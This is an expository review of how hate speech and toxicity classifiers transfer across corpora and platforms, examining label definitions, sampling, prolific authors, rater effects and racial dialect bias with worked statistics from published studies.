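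### Labels and topics

The platform explains little of the variation. In *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalise across datasets?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) looked for what explains the rest. They gave equivalent labels in nine public English corpora a common name, then trained 1,698 classifiers of four types, including BERT and its relative ALBERT. Classifiers trained on broad labels such as "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" transferred better than those trained on "hate speech".

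The advantage for broad labels makes sense if much toxic text contains the same swear words everywhere, while hate speech depends on the target and on what a corpus's builders count as an attack. Yin and Zubiaga also attribute the difference to disagreement about what hate speech is, and note that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) found the same advantage.

Fortuna and her co-authors then trained a random forest to predict how well each classifier would transfer. A classifier had to do well on its own corpus to do well elsewhere. The training label, the target label and the share of unfamiliar words in the new corpus mattered about as much. The effect of unfamiliar words is expected under covariate shift. But the 1,698 classifiers were built from only nine corpora, so they are far from independent observations, and another nine corpora might well produce a different ranking of these factors.

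Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, held more things constant. They collected 100,000 English tweets and 100,000 Turkish ones, with 20,000 in each language on each of five topics: religion, gender, race, politics and sports. The platform, the collection method, the definitions and the pool of student raters were the same throughout, so only the topic changed. They measured transfer by a recovery ratio,

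recovery(S, T) = M(S, T) / M(T, T),

where M(S, T) is the score on topic T of a classifier trained on topic S. It amounts to reading down a column. On average, a classifier trained on another topic recovered 96% of the home-trained score in English and 92% in Turkish.

Those losses are much smaller than the ones in the other grids, but the measure makes them look smaller than they are. Toraman and colleagues used weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, and two thirds of the English tweets are normal. Calling every English tweet normal would already recover about 64%. Hateful tweets make up only 7.3% of the English corpus, so a 30-point drop in F1 on them would lower the total by only about 2 points. In the Turkish corpus, 27.6% of tweets are hateful, which may be one reason the losses there look larger.

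They also report that sports "cannot generalize to other domains", but this again depends on which scores are compared. The English sports classifier scored 11% lower on other domains than on sports tweets, which were the easiest of the five sets. It recovered about 94% of the scores of classifiers trained on those other domains, almost the same as the politics classifier's 95%. The sports classifier's weakness is clearer in Turkish, where it recovered 88%.

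The paper also includes a small cross-platform test. HateXplain, a BERT classifier whose training corpus of 20,000 posts is less than half tweets, scored 0.769 on the English tweets without further training. A BERT classifier trained on the tweets themselves scored 0.816. HateXplain's score was 94% of that, close to the result for a classifier trained on a neighbouring Twitter topic. HateXplain was trained on the same three labels (hate, offensive and normal), so a corpus with matching labels can apparently transfer well even if much of it comes from elsewhere. The same caution about weighted F1 applies to these scores.

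### Borrowing from several communities

The best-known success in transfer is older than any of these grids. *The Bag of Communities* (2017), a paper from the human-computer interaction conference CHI, measures how closely a post resembles posts from nine communities on 4chan, Reddit, Voat and MetaFilter. It uses these similarities to detect abuse in a different major online community. A post that reads like 4chan is more suspect than one that reads like MetaFilter, a discussion site with active moderators.

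With no examples from the target community, the method was right about 75% of the time. A second version, which kept learning from the decisions of the community's own moderators, reached 91% after 100,000 moderated posts and beat classifiers trained only on that community's data. Georgia Tech (2017) presented the method as a way to help sites that can't gather enough data of their own, at a time when many were shutting their comment sections.

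Posts from the nine source communities needed no raters because each post's community served as its label. This avoids mismatched definitions among the source corpora and uses differences between platforms as evidence, whereas most methods treat them as a nuisance. Drawing on nine communities also reduces the influence of any one community's quirks. The increase from 75% to 91% suggests that posts from the target community still helped considerably, but it doesn't show whether the method learned the community's language or its moderators' rules. The 75% is also hard to judge without knowing how common toxic posts were.

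Classifiers trained on some single corpora can also work well across platforms. Yin and Zubiaga report that Wiegand and colleagues' three best corpora came mainly from Wikipedia, Twitter and the old discussion network Usenet, and that classifiers trained on any one of them scored above 70 F1 points on the others. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) also reports that some corpora transfer much better than others, and that pooling corpora improves performance.

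### Tests with newer models

The grids above date from 2018 to 2022, and their models are far weaker than current ones. Pretraining on much of the internet probably exposes a language model to Twitter slang, chess commentary and 4chan posts before it is trained on a toxicity corpus, so unfamiliar text should reduce its performance less.

Recent evidence on transfer between platforms is limited. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, Nge, Su and colleagues (2026) report scores for several newer models trained and tested on data from the same source. The strongest overall, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had a macro-F1 of 0.91 on posts from Gab and Reddit and 0.82 on Stormfront, but only 0.48 on tweets from American extremist groups, many of which express hate implicitly. A word-frequency model scored 0.87, 0.56 and 0.41 on the same three datasets, so the larger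 model helped a great deal on Stormfront but little on the tweets. If a future classifier trained on Gab scores 0.48 on those tweets, it will match gpt-oss-20b trained on the tweets themselves.

Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, collected 2,455 memes and their accompanying posts from 4chan's politics board, X (formerly Twitter) and the Chinese network Weibo. To compare the platforms, they asked general-purpose models that handle both images and text whether each meme was hateful, without training them on any of the memes. The table gives each model's recall.

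| Model | 4chan | X | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 71% | 26% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 53% | 18% | 6% |

All four models caught a smaller share of the hateful memes on X and Weibo than on 4chan. Google's Gemini 3 found only 14 of the 132 hateful memes from X, yet its accuracy was higher there than on 4chan (77% against 69%) because only about 25% of the X memes were hateful, compared with about 76% on 4chan and 23% on Weibo. A difference in prevalence alone doesn't change recall, so the lower recall on X and Weibo must have another cause.

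Classifier results may differ across these platforms for several reasons. Xing and colleagues found that hateful posts on 4chan are full of slurs, while those on X tend to concern wars and politicians, and those on Weibo name nations. The posts are mostly in English on 4chan, in a mixture of languages on X, and mostly in Chinese on Weibo. Nobody trained a model on each platform, so there are no same-platform results to show how hard the X and Weibo memes are in themselves.

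The labels may also favour some models. Three models proposed the labels, people settled the disagreements, and three graduates then voted on every item. One of those models was Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier relative of the Qwen model that did best in the test. Some of Gemini's misses could therefore reflect a different standard from the one used for the labels. Even so, Qwen's recall was only 5 points lower on X than on 4chan, so a drop as large as Gemini's is not inevitable.

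### Black and white on a chessboard

On 28 June 2020, YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel during a podcast with the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, citing "harmful and dangerous" content, and restored it within 24 hours. Radić suspected that talk of black against white was to blame. YouTube gave no further explanation, so nobody outside the company knows whether a classifier was involved or whether the block was a transfer failure.

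Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, tested whether public research classifiers would make such a mistake. They gathered 681,995 comments on 8,818 videos from five chess channels and classified them with two models, Davidson and colleagues' classifier, which was trained on Twitter, and a BERT model trained on the Stormfront corpus.

The Twitter classifier flagged 1.25% of the comments as hate speech (about 8,500), and the Stormfront classifier flagged 0.43% (about 2,900). Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh read 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged and judged 82.4% harmless, 11.9% hateful and 5.7% unclear. One of the harmless comments included "White's attack on Black is brutal". Words like "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" probably triggered the flags, much as "kill" probably would if a classifier trained on news were applied to game chat.

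Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh call the 82.4% a high false positive rate, but it is the share of flagged comments that were harmless. The false positive rate in the usual sense was far lower. The Twitter classifier flagged 1.25% of the chess comments, and in a separate sample of 100 that it flagged, 87 were harmless. It therefore wrongly flagged about 1.1% of chess comments, or one in 90. The Stormfront classifier, with 82 harmless in 100, wrongly flagged about one in 280.

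The scores that Davidson and colleagues published for hate speech (precision 0.44, recall 0.61, prevalence 5%) imply that their best Twitter model wrongly flagged about 4% of the tweets that were not hate speech. If the version used on YouTube performs similarly, its false positive rate was lower among chess players, at 1.1%, though Davidson's corpus is an unusually hard test because every tweet in it contains a Hatebase term. The classifier's precision on chess was poor, about 5%, largely because hate speech is so rare there. With the same false positive rate and a recall of 0.61, precision would be about 74% at the prevalence of Davidson's corpus.

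In samples of 100 flagged comments per classifier, 15 of those flagged by the Stormfront classifier were hateful, against 5 for the other. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suggest that the Stormfront classifier did better because its training had covered hate against Black people in more varied contexts. By extrapolation from the samples, though, both classifiers found about 430 hateful comments, and the Stormfront classifier raised about a third as many false alarms. The two were also different kinds of model, so the training corpus may not explain the difference.

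Chess vocabulary clearly affected which harmless comments the classifiers flagged. But Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh didn't include a control group, such as comments on cooking videos run through the same two classifiers, so we can't tell whether chess vocabulary made them flag more harmless comments overall.

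## Experiments that separate the platform from sampling and labelling

When a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments does badly on tweets, the two datasets differ not only in platform but also in the team that collected them, the sampling rule, the authors, the raters and the definition the raters applied. *xList-Hate* (2026) attributes poor transfer to differing definitions, uneven sampling and accidental links between words and labels, but doesn't say how much each contributes. A few experiments hold some of these factors constant while changing another, which gives a rough idea of how much each one affects transfer.

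### Topic words that give the label away

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared two Twitter corpora, so the platform can't explain the differences they found. Founta's corpus is close to a random sample. Waseem and Hovy built theirs by searching for terms likely to turn up abuse. For every word w, Wiegand and his co-authors calculated its pointwise mutual information with the abusive class,

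PMI(w, abuse) = log [p(w | abuse) / p(w)],

which is high when a word is more common in abusive tweets than in the corpus as a whole. The top ten words in Founta's corpus are all swear words, slurs or insults. In Waseem and Hovy's, the top four are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". The search had brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and almost all the tweets containing such words were sexist.

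A classifier trained on that corpus learns to associate football with abuse. Wiegand and his co-authors tested one on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were, so at least nine in ten of its flags were wrong. They used FastText, a simple model that averages word vectors. A model that processes whole sentences might depend less on single words.

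They then deleted 25 harmless topic words from the corpus and trained and tested on what was left. Macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 0.76. These losses understate the bias, since the 25 words were picked only from the 100 most predictive words.

Testing across corpora gave much larger falls. The table shows three of their six corpora, with macro-F1 from cross-validation on the diagonal.

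| Trained on | Tested on Wikipedia (Kaggle) | Tested on Founta | Tested on Waseem and Hovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Kaggle) | **0.88** | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Founta | 0.85 | **0.87** | 0.65 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.61 | 0.61 | **0.80** |

On Founta's tweets, the Wikipedia classifier came within 2 points of the classifier trained on those tweets, while the one trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets was 26 points behind. The Waseem and Hovy classifier was 27 points behind on Wikipedia, so testing it on the platform it was trained on barely helped. The only hint of a platform effect is in the right-hand column, where training on Founta's tweets beat training on Wikipedia by 4 to 5 points.

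Wiegand and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to sampling. The builders of the Wikipedia corpus and Founta's both started with random samples and then added likely abuse, and the two corpora transfer well to each other. But they also share a broad definition of abuse. Wiegand and colleagues merged all harmful labels into one class, which makes the label names match but not the definitions behind them, although they say it removes the differences between labelling schemes. A politely worded stereotype about women counts as abuse in Waseem and Hovy's corpus and may well not in Founta's. The 26-point loss therefore reflects the combined effects of sampling, definition and authorship.

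### The same sampling rules inside one corpus

Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, objected that Wiegand's six corpora differ in their sources as well as in their sampling. They applied both sampling rules within each of two corpora, the Kaggle Wikipedia corpus and Civil Comments. From each corpus they drew three random samples of 20,000 comments, and three samples of the same size made up of comments containing words for contentious topics, such as "immigration", "muslim" or "feminism". Within a corpus, the platform, the definition and the pool of raters stayed the same. They trained and tested a support vector machine on each sample. The table gives its average F1 on the toxic class.

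| Corpus | Random samples | Topic samples |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Kaggle) | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Civil Comments | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling rule, because changing the rule made a difference of only about 1%. That figure is too low for the toxic class, where topic sampling lowered scores by 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments. It is closer to the results for harmless comments, which are easy to classify in every sample. Their conclusion still holds, since the gap between the two sources was 32 points with random sampling and 23 with topic sampling.

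Toxic comments were less common in the topic samples from Wikipedia (6.2% against 9.5%), but with recall and the false positive rate held fixed, that would explain only about 2 of the 14 points in F1. The choice of topic also matters. When Razo and Kübler picked only Civil Comments posts that mentioned "Trump", F1 rose to 0.39, above the score for random samples.

Differences between toxicity corpora can come from how the comments were sampled as well as from the platforms. Razo and Kübler drew up a list of 151 clearly abusive words with the help of three native speakers. At least one of these words appears in 64% of the toxic Wikipedia comments but only 32% of the toxic Civil Comments posts, so a classifier that counts words will detect the toxic Wikipedia comments more easily. Wikipedia editors may be ruder than people commenting on the news, but the builders of the Wikipedia corpus also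 sought out comments by blocked users. Part of the apparent platform effect therefore comes from this earlier sampling decision, which Razo and Kübler inherited with the corpus.

The two studies seem to contradict each other because they measured different things. Wiegand and his co-authors kept the platform constant in their Twitter comparison and tested transfer, but let the definition and the tweets' authors vary. Razo and Kübler kept the definition and the raters constant, but tested each classifier only on the kind of sample it was trained on. They never trained on a topic sample and tested on a random one, which they list as future work. A score on data from the training corpus can't replace that test. In Waseem and Hovy's corpus, the word "football" raised the classifier's score on the corpus itself but made it perform badly on other tweets about football.

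### A few prolific authors

Another problem with Waseem and Hovy's corpus is that a single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in Wiegand's copy. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, tested how much such prolific users had inflated published results. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets among the 14,949 they could still download. Going by their figures for those two users, a program that recognised only these accounts and labelled everything they wrote as hateful would have a macro-F1 of roughly 0.84, with sexist, racist and harmless tweets as separate classes. Arango and her co-authors put it at 0.87.

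Two neural networks had published F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94, but both scores rested on mistakes. The developers of the first network had learned its word vectors from the whole corpus, including the test tweets. The developers of the second had duplicated hateful tweets before splitting the corpus, so copies of the same tweet appeared in both the training and test sets. Rerunning the networks without these mistakes lowered macro-F1 to 0.73 and 0.80. Anyone who measures a fall in transfer from the published scores therefore overstates it by 14 to 20 points.

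Next, Arango and colleagues split the corpus so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets. The networks now only had to tell hateful tweets from harmless ones, which should be easier than using three classes. Their macro-F1 scores, averaged over three splits, were 0.44 and 0.35, and they caught only 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets. When Arango and colleagues trained the same networks on the whole corpus and tested them on HatEval, a separate Twitter corpus about immigrants and women, both scored about 0.47. So tweets by new authors in the same corpus were at least as hard for these networks to classify as tweets from a new corpus.

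This result is the most dramatic of any experiment here, even though the platform, search terms and definition stayed the same. The split changes more than the authors' names, because an author who writes hundreds of tweets brings favourite topics and phrases, and the split removes those too. At least 85% of each class had to stay in the training part, so the main racist author could never be in the test part, and the hateful test tweets must have been mostly sexist. The reported averages also imply that about half of the test tweets were hateful, compared with a third of the corpus.

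Arango and her co-authors then tried to repair the corpus by keeping at most 250 tweets per user in each class and adding hateful tweets from Davidson's corpus. After training on the revised corpus, the two networks reached F1 scores of 0.53 and 0.62 on the hateful class in HatEval, up from 0.21 and 0.22. The researchers took this as further evidence that the distribution of tweets across users matters.

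The improvement is less impressive given that flagging every tweet in HatEval would give an F1 of 0.59. After the repair, the first network flagged 64% of the hateful tweets and 58% of the harmless ones, so it had mainly learned to flag more. The second did better, flagging 87% of the hateful tweets and 68% of the harmless ones. The share of hateful tweets in the training data had also risen from 32% to 42%, and many of them now came from another corpus. Because the repair changed at least the authors, the share of hateful tweets and their source at the same time, the results show little about the effect of authors alone.

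### Harmless comments about editing Wikipedia

The platform also shapes which topics a corpus contains. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) removed some of these topics from a Wikipedia corpus of about 160,000 comments and measured the effect on classifying tweets.

1. They fitted a topic model, which treats each comment as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. It doesn't use the toxicity labels. They chose 20 topics because the leading words hung together best at that number.
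2. They assigned every comment to its most probable topic.
3. They read the ten leading words of each topic and sorted the topics into three groups. Two topics were general, with words like "think" and "time". Seven concerned swearing, personal attacks or groups that often suffer abuse. The other eleven were mostly about the work of Wikipedia, with words like "page", "edit" and "source".
4. They trained BERT on the full corpus, then on a version without the harmless comments in the eleven Wikipedia topics, and then on a version without any comments in those topics.
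5. They tested all three classifiers on tweets from Founta's corpus and from Waseem and Hovy's.

Wikipedia topics make up 54% of the corpus, but they contain 58% of the harmless comments and only 18% of the toxic ones. That works out to about 3% of comments being toxic in Wikipedia topics, against 17% in the rest. A classifier can therefore learn to treat talk about editing as a sign that a comment is harmless, and the absence of such talk, which is nearly universal on Twitter, as a weak sign of toxicity.

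The first four rows show the share of harmful tweets each classifier flagged, and the last row shows the share of harmless tweets it did not flag.

| Tweets | Full corpus | Without harmless Wikipedia topics | Without all Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 35% | 40% | 32% |
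| Harmless (Founta) | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Removing the harmless comments about editing, which made up more than half the corpus, raised macro-F1 on the tweets from 0.89 to 0.91. Macro-F1 on Wikipedia stayed at 0.89, so those comments didn't improve the classifier even on the platform they came from.

Removing harmless examples usually makes a classifier flag more of everything. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko checked this by deleting harmless comments at random, which increased both the share of abuse caught and the number of false alarms. Tripling the corpus from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones, changed nothing. So neither class balance nor size can explain an improvement in every row. When they trained only on the Wikipedia topics, the classifier wrongly flagged far more harmless tweets.

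This is the clearest measurement of a factor that comes from the source platform itself, and the factor's effect is small. Removing it raised macro-F1 by 2 points and recall by at most 5 points on any class. Recall differs far more between rows. The full classifier caught 94% of the tweets that Founta's raters labelled abusive but 26% of those that Waseem and Hovy labelled sexist, though both sets come from Twitter.

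### Labels that share a name

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko attribute much of that difference to definitions. The raters of the Wikipedia corpus labelled comments likely to drive people out of a discussion, which is close to what Founta's raters meant by abusive. Sexism is a narrower category and is often expressed politely. The classifier caught all the sexist tweets that fell under its swearing topic but had trouble with those that contained no swearing. The small number of sexist comments in the Wikipedia corpus may also have contributed, since it gave the classifier few examples to learn from.

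Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the labels of six corpora. They represented each message as the average of its word vectors, averaged the messages under each label, and measured the distances between labels. Davidson's "hate speech" was close to HatEval's "hate speech" and to "identity hate" in the Kaggle corpus, but further from Waseem and Hovy's racism and sexism. "Toxic" in the Kaggle corpus and "aggression" in TRAC were not close, although both are meant as umbrella terms.

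The written definitions differ as well. Waseem and Hovy's has eleven criteria, including support for certain hashtags and criticism of a minority without a well-founded argument. Davidson's covers language that expresses hatred or is meant to humiliate or insult a group, and is written to exclude much offensive language. In the Kaggle corpus, insults and obscenity are supposed to be kinds of toxicity, but 301 comments are labelled "insult" but not "toxic", and 317 are labelled "obscene" but not "toxic".

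But average word vectors pick up topics as well as definitions. Fortuna and her co-authors couldn't explain why Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets were so close to TRAC's aggressive comments. Wiegand's study suggests they may be close because both corpora are full of arguments about Muslims. An account called "Vile Islam" posted nearly all the racist tweets, and in TRAC even common Arabic names are associated with abuse.

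In a second experiment, Fortuna and colleagues ran Perspective on each label together with the harmless posts from the same corpus. For hate speech, its F1 was highest on Davidson's tweets, lower on HatEval and lowest on the Kaggle comments, even though those comments come from Wikipedia, which was also a source of Perspective's training data. They take this as proof that the definition of hate speech differs between corpora. Prevalence could also explain the ranking, because F1 falls as the class being detected becomes rarer. Hateful tweets were about 26% of the posts tested from Davidson's corpus, while identity hate is one of the small classes in the Kaggle corpus.

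Some disagreements between corpora come from how they define a label. Edman and colleagues point out that HatEval counts a tweet as "targeted" only if it is aimed at an individual, whereas HASOC also counts tweets aimed at groups. A tweet attacking all immigrants would therefore be "targeted" in HASOC but not in HatEval. The options given to raters can also change what gets labelled as hate speech. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) had raters label its Twitter corpus using only "hate speech" and "normal". Many raters marked pornographic posts as hate speech, although the guidelines told them not to, because they had no other way to mark a post as offensive.

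### Who labels the posts, and what they see

Raters still have to interpret a definition, so different raters may produce different labels. There is little direct evidence on how large this effect is.

In the Dota 2 trial, adding two non-gamers to the four gamers lowered Fleiss' kappa only from 0.785 to 0.755, but the second figure includes the gamers' agreement with each other. If kappa is treated as an average over pairs of raters, the pairs with at least one non-gamer had a kappa of about 0.735. The gap is modest and comes from only six people, and agreement over all messages can hide serious disagreement about the few that depend on slang.

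Telling raters more about the author can also change their labels. Razo and Kübler cite an experiment by Sap and colleagues (2019) in which raters prompted to think about a tweet's dialect and its author's race called fewer AAE tweets abusive.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus from the University of California, Berkeley would allow a larger comparison, because its raters reported their own race. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) selected 44,813 individual ratings from it, all for comments about people of colour. But a rater's race doesn't show whether they belong to the community where a comment appeared. For example, a Black rater who has never used Reddit may still miss a Reddit joke.

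The preceding conversation matters too. Pérez (2023) calls the focus on isolated messages a limitation of hate speech detection. The Stormfront raters opened earlier posts for about one sentence in ten, but nobody labelled the same sentences both with and without access to those posts, so we can't tell how many labels the posts changed.

### One set of labels on two platforms

To isolate the platform, researchers need corpora from two platforms with the same definition and comparable raters. Two studies come close.

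*Benchmarking Aggression Identification in Social Media* (Kumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest for which TRAC was made. Every team received 15,000 Facebook comments in English, Hindi or both, labelled as openly aggressive, covertly aggressive or harmless. The organisers then tested the systems on new Facebook comments and on a surprise set of tweets with the same three labels. The best weighted F1 in English was 0.64 on Facebook and 0.60 on Twitter, while in Hindi it was 0.64 on Facebook and 0.50 on Twitter.

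The 4-point loss in English is far smaller than most losses in the transfer grids. But the best scores on the two platforms could come from different teams, and the one team whose system did better on Twitter than on Facebook had also used Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Nobody trained a system on tweets with these labels, so the Hindi score may have dropped 14 points only because the tweets were harder to classify. Participants also complained about the labels, and Kumar and colleagues concede that some looked "highly implausible".

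The second study supports the opposite conclusion. Sheth and colleagues used about 11,000 Gab posts and 9,000 tweets, all labelled by the HateXplain project. They trained HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive Reddit posts, separately on each set. The Gab classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.89 on Gab and 0.63 on Twitter. The Twitter classifier scored 0.86 on Twitter and 0.63 on Gab.

Hateful posts make up 75.5% of the Gab set and 26.5% of the Twitter set, so prevalence must explain part of the drop in macro-F1, but it can't explain all of it. If recall and the false positive rate had stayed the same, the change in prevalence could have lowered macro-F1 by at most about 12 points for the Gab classifier, which lost 26, and 15 points for the Twitter classifier, which lost 23. That leaves at least 14 and 8 points, respectively, to explain. The platform's language may account for them, but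 so may differences in the groups targeted or in how the project picked posts on each site.

The table lists the measured losses alongside what could still explain them. The figures are based on different scores and models, so they can't be added together.

| Suspected cause | Evidence | Size | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic words | Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 words | 6 points of macro-F1 at home | Little, but other biased words remain |
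| Sampling rule | Razo and Kübler sampled one corpus in two ways | 5 and 14 points of toxic-class F1 at home | Prevalence, about 2 of the 14 points |
| Prolific authors | Arango and colleagues separated authors | Macro-F1 down to 0.44 and 0.35 | The authors' topics, more sexist tweets, prevalence |
| Topics of the source platform | Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko removed editing talk | 2 points of macro-F1 on tweets | Little |
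| Definition | The same classifier on two Twitter labels | Recall of 94% against 26% | Sampling, few sexist examples in training |
| Platform, with shared labels | Kumar and colleagues | 4 points in English, 14 in Hindi | Harder tweets, different winning systems |
| Platform, with shared labels | Sheth and colleagues | 26 and 23 points of macro-F1 | Prevalence, targeted groups, sampling |

Differences in sampling, in who wrote the posts and in definitions can each reduce a classifier's performance substantially, even on the same platform. The platform itself could account for anywhere from a few points to more than ten, because no published study seems to have isolated its effect. Doing so would require two separately collected samples from each of two platforms, all with the same sampling rule, definition and pool of raters. Researchers would train a classifier on each sample and test it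 on the other three. The drop in performance between samples from the same platform would show the effect of a new set of posts, and any further drop between platforms would be due to the platform. Researchers would also have to equalise prevalence across the samples, as *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) did by resampling its corpora to 30% hate speech.

Existing corpora don't quite let us separate the effect of the platform from the effects of sampling and labelling. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) applies one codebook to Twitter, Reddit and Gab, but its English tweets come from people who had answered a survey, while its Reddit and Gab posts come from searches for hate speech. Wu and Resnick used the same news stories and rater pool for three platforms, but each of their samples contains only about 90 to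 150 toxic comments, too few to train a classifier on.

The Berkeley corpus is the best candidate for the missing comparison. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) reports that 40% of the corpus's comments came from Reddit, 40% from Twitter and 20% from YouTube, and that all were labelled with the same form. The sampling favoured comments that seemed likely to mention identity groups or contain hate speech, but every comment in the pool had some chance of selection, so weighting could correct for this preference, which it can't do for a keyword search. Splitting each platform's comments in two, by author where possible, would provide most of what the comparison needs.

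## Dialect and reclaimed words in corpora and filters

An average F1 score doesn't show whose posts a classifier gets wrong. A filter can score well overall and still silence a community if its mistakes fall mainly on people who write in a particular way. Most research on this problem concerns African American English (AAE), a variety of English spoken mainly by Black Americans, with its own grammatical rules.

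A classifier can come to treat the ordinary words of a dialect as signs of harm by two routes.

African American English (AAE) may be common in a corpus, with raters labelling too much of it harmful. Davidson's 2017 Twitter corpus seems to be an example. Its builders searched for terms from Hatebase, and some terms associated with AAE speakers were more common on Twitter than the other terms on the list. According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019), the search therefore collected a disproportionate amount of AAE. Raters labelled much of it offensive.

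A dialect may also be nearly absent from the corpus, so that the classifier learns its words only from abuse. The same can happen with any word that a group uses for itself. Dixon and colleagues (2018) found that the Perspective API, trained on Wikipedia talk comments, gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". Many of the training comments containing "gay" used it as an insult.

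Labelling more posts can supply missing harmless examples, but it won't help if the raters mislabel the dialect.

### African American English in Twitter corpora

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for dialect bias in Davidson's corpus and Founta's. Tweets come without dialect labels, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect with a model by Blodgett and colleagues (2016). Blodgett's team had combined about 60 million tweets with census data on the places they came from, so that the model could learn which words are typical of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods. The model gives each tweet a probability of being African American English (AAE) and a probability of being "white-aligned" English.

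The estimated probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" in Davidson's corpus (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in Founta's (r = 0.36). Its correlation with "hate speech" in Davidson's corpus was slightly negative (r = −0.06).

Classifiers trained on the two corpora learned the association. Among tweets not labeled "offensive", the Davidson classifier flagged 46% of the AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of the white-aligned ones. The Founta classifier wrongly flagged 26% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.

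Even so, the Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones (94% against 88%). Both results can hold only if few of the AAE tweets, at most about 12% based on the two figures, had a label other than "offensive". The classifier therefore had few examples of harmless AAE to learn from, and its high accuracy on AAE tweets obscured that shortage.

Sap and colleagues then ran both classifiers on tweets from outside the corpora. The Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average 39% probability of being offensive, compared with 19% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier's averages for "abusive" were 25% and 11%. These results are the source of the often repeated finding that classifiers are up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive. The differences show bias only if the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, which the researchers state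 as an assumption.

A second set of tweets came from 4,132 people who reported their own race in a survey. On these tweets, the Davidson classifier's averages were 20% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors, a ratio of 1.5. This comparison is stronger evidence of a racial disparity because it doesn't depend on the dialect model. It probably understates the effect on AAE, since many African Americans don't use AAE in every tweet, or at all.

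To find out how much the raters contributed, Sap and colleagues had crowd workers judge 1,351 tweets from the two corpora under three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race along with the tweet. Each tweet got five ratings per condition, from different workers. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

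| What raters saw | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so the platform can't explain the differences. But besides naming a dialect or a race, the instructions in the second and third conditions told raters that certain terms, such as the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The experiment therefore shows that raters follow such guidance, and it may overstate the effect of the dialect label alone. About three quarters of the raters were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

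Davidson and colleagues trained a simple word-and-phrase classifier on each of five Twitter corpora and ran all five on the same two sets of tweets. The Blodgett model estimated that the users who wrote the first set, 1.1 million tweets, mostly wrote AAE, and that those who wrote the second, 14.5 million tweets, mostly wrote white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the Davidson corpus labeled 17.3% of the AAE users' tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the other set. The one trained on the Founta corpus labeled 17.8% abusive, compared with 8.0%. The only harmful label applied more often to the white-aligned set was racism, from Waseem and Hovy's corpus, and the classifier gave it to at most 0.3% of either set.

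### Separating dialect from swearing and topic

The Blodgett model estimates a tweet's dialect from its words. If a swear word is more common in Black neighbourhoods, a tweet containing it gets a higher AAE score and is also more likely to be labelled abusive, whatever else it says. Topics can have the same effect. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, found that some topics in Founta's corpus are both strongly associated with AAE and often labelled abusive. So the correlations between AAE and abuse labels might reflect what people tweet about, or how much they swear, more than their dialect.

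Sap and colleagues checked whether a single word was responsible for the correlations by removing all tweets containing it and recalculating, one word at a time. The correlations barely changed except when they removed tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "-a", which lowered the correlation between AAE and "hateful" in Founta's corpus from 0.14 to 0.05. Each test still left in tweets with other swear words, though.

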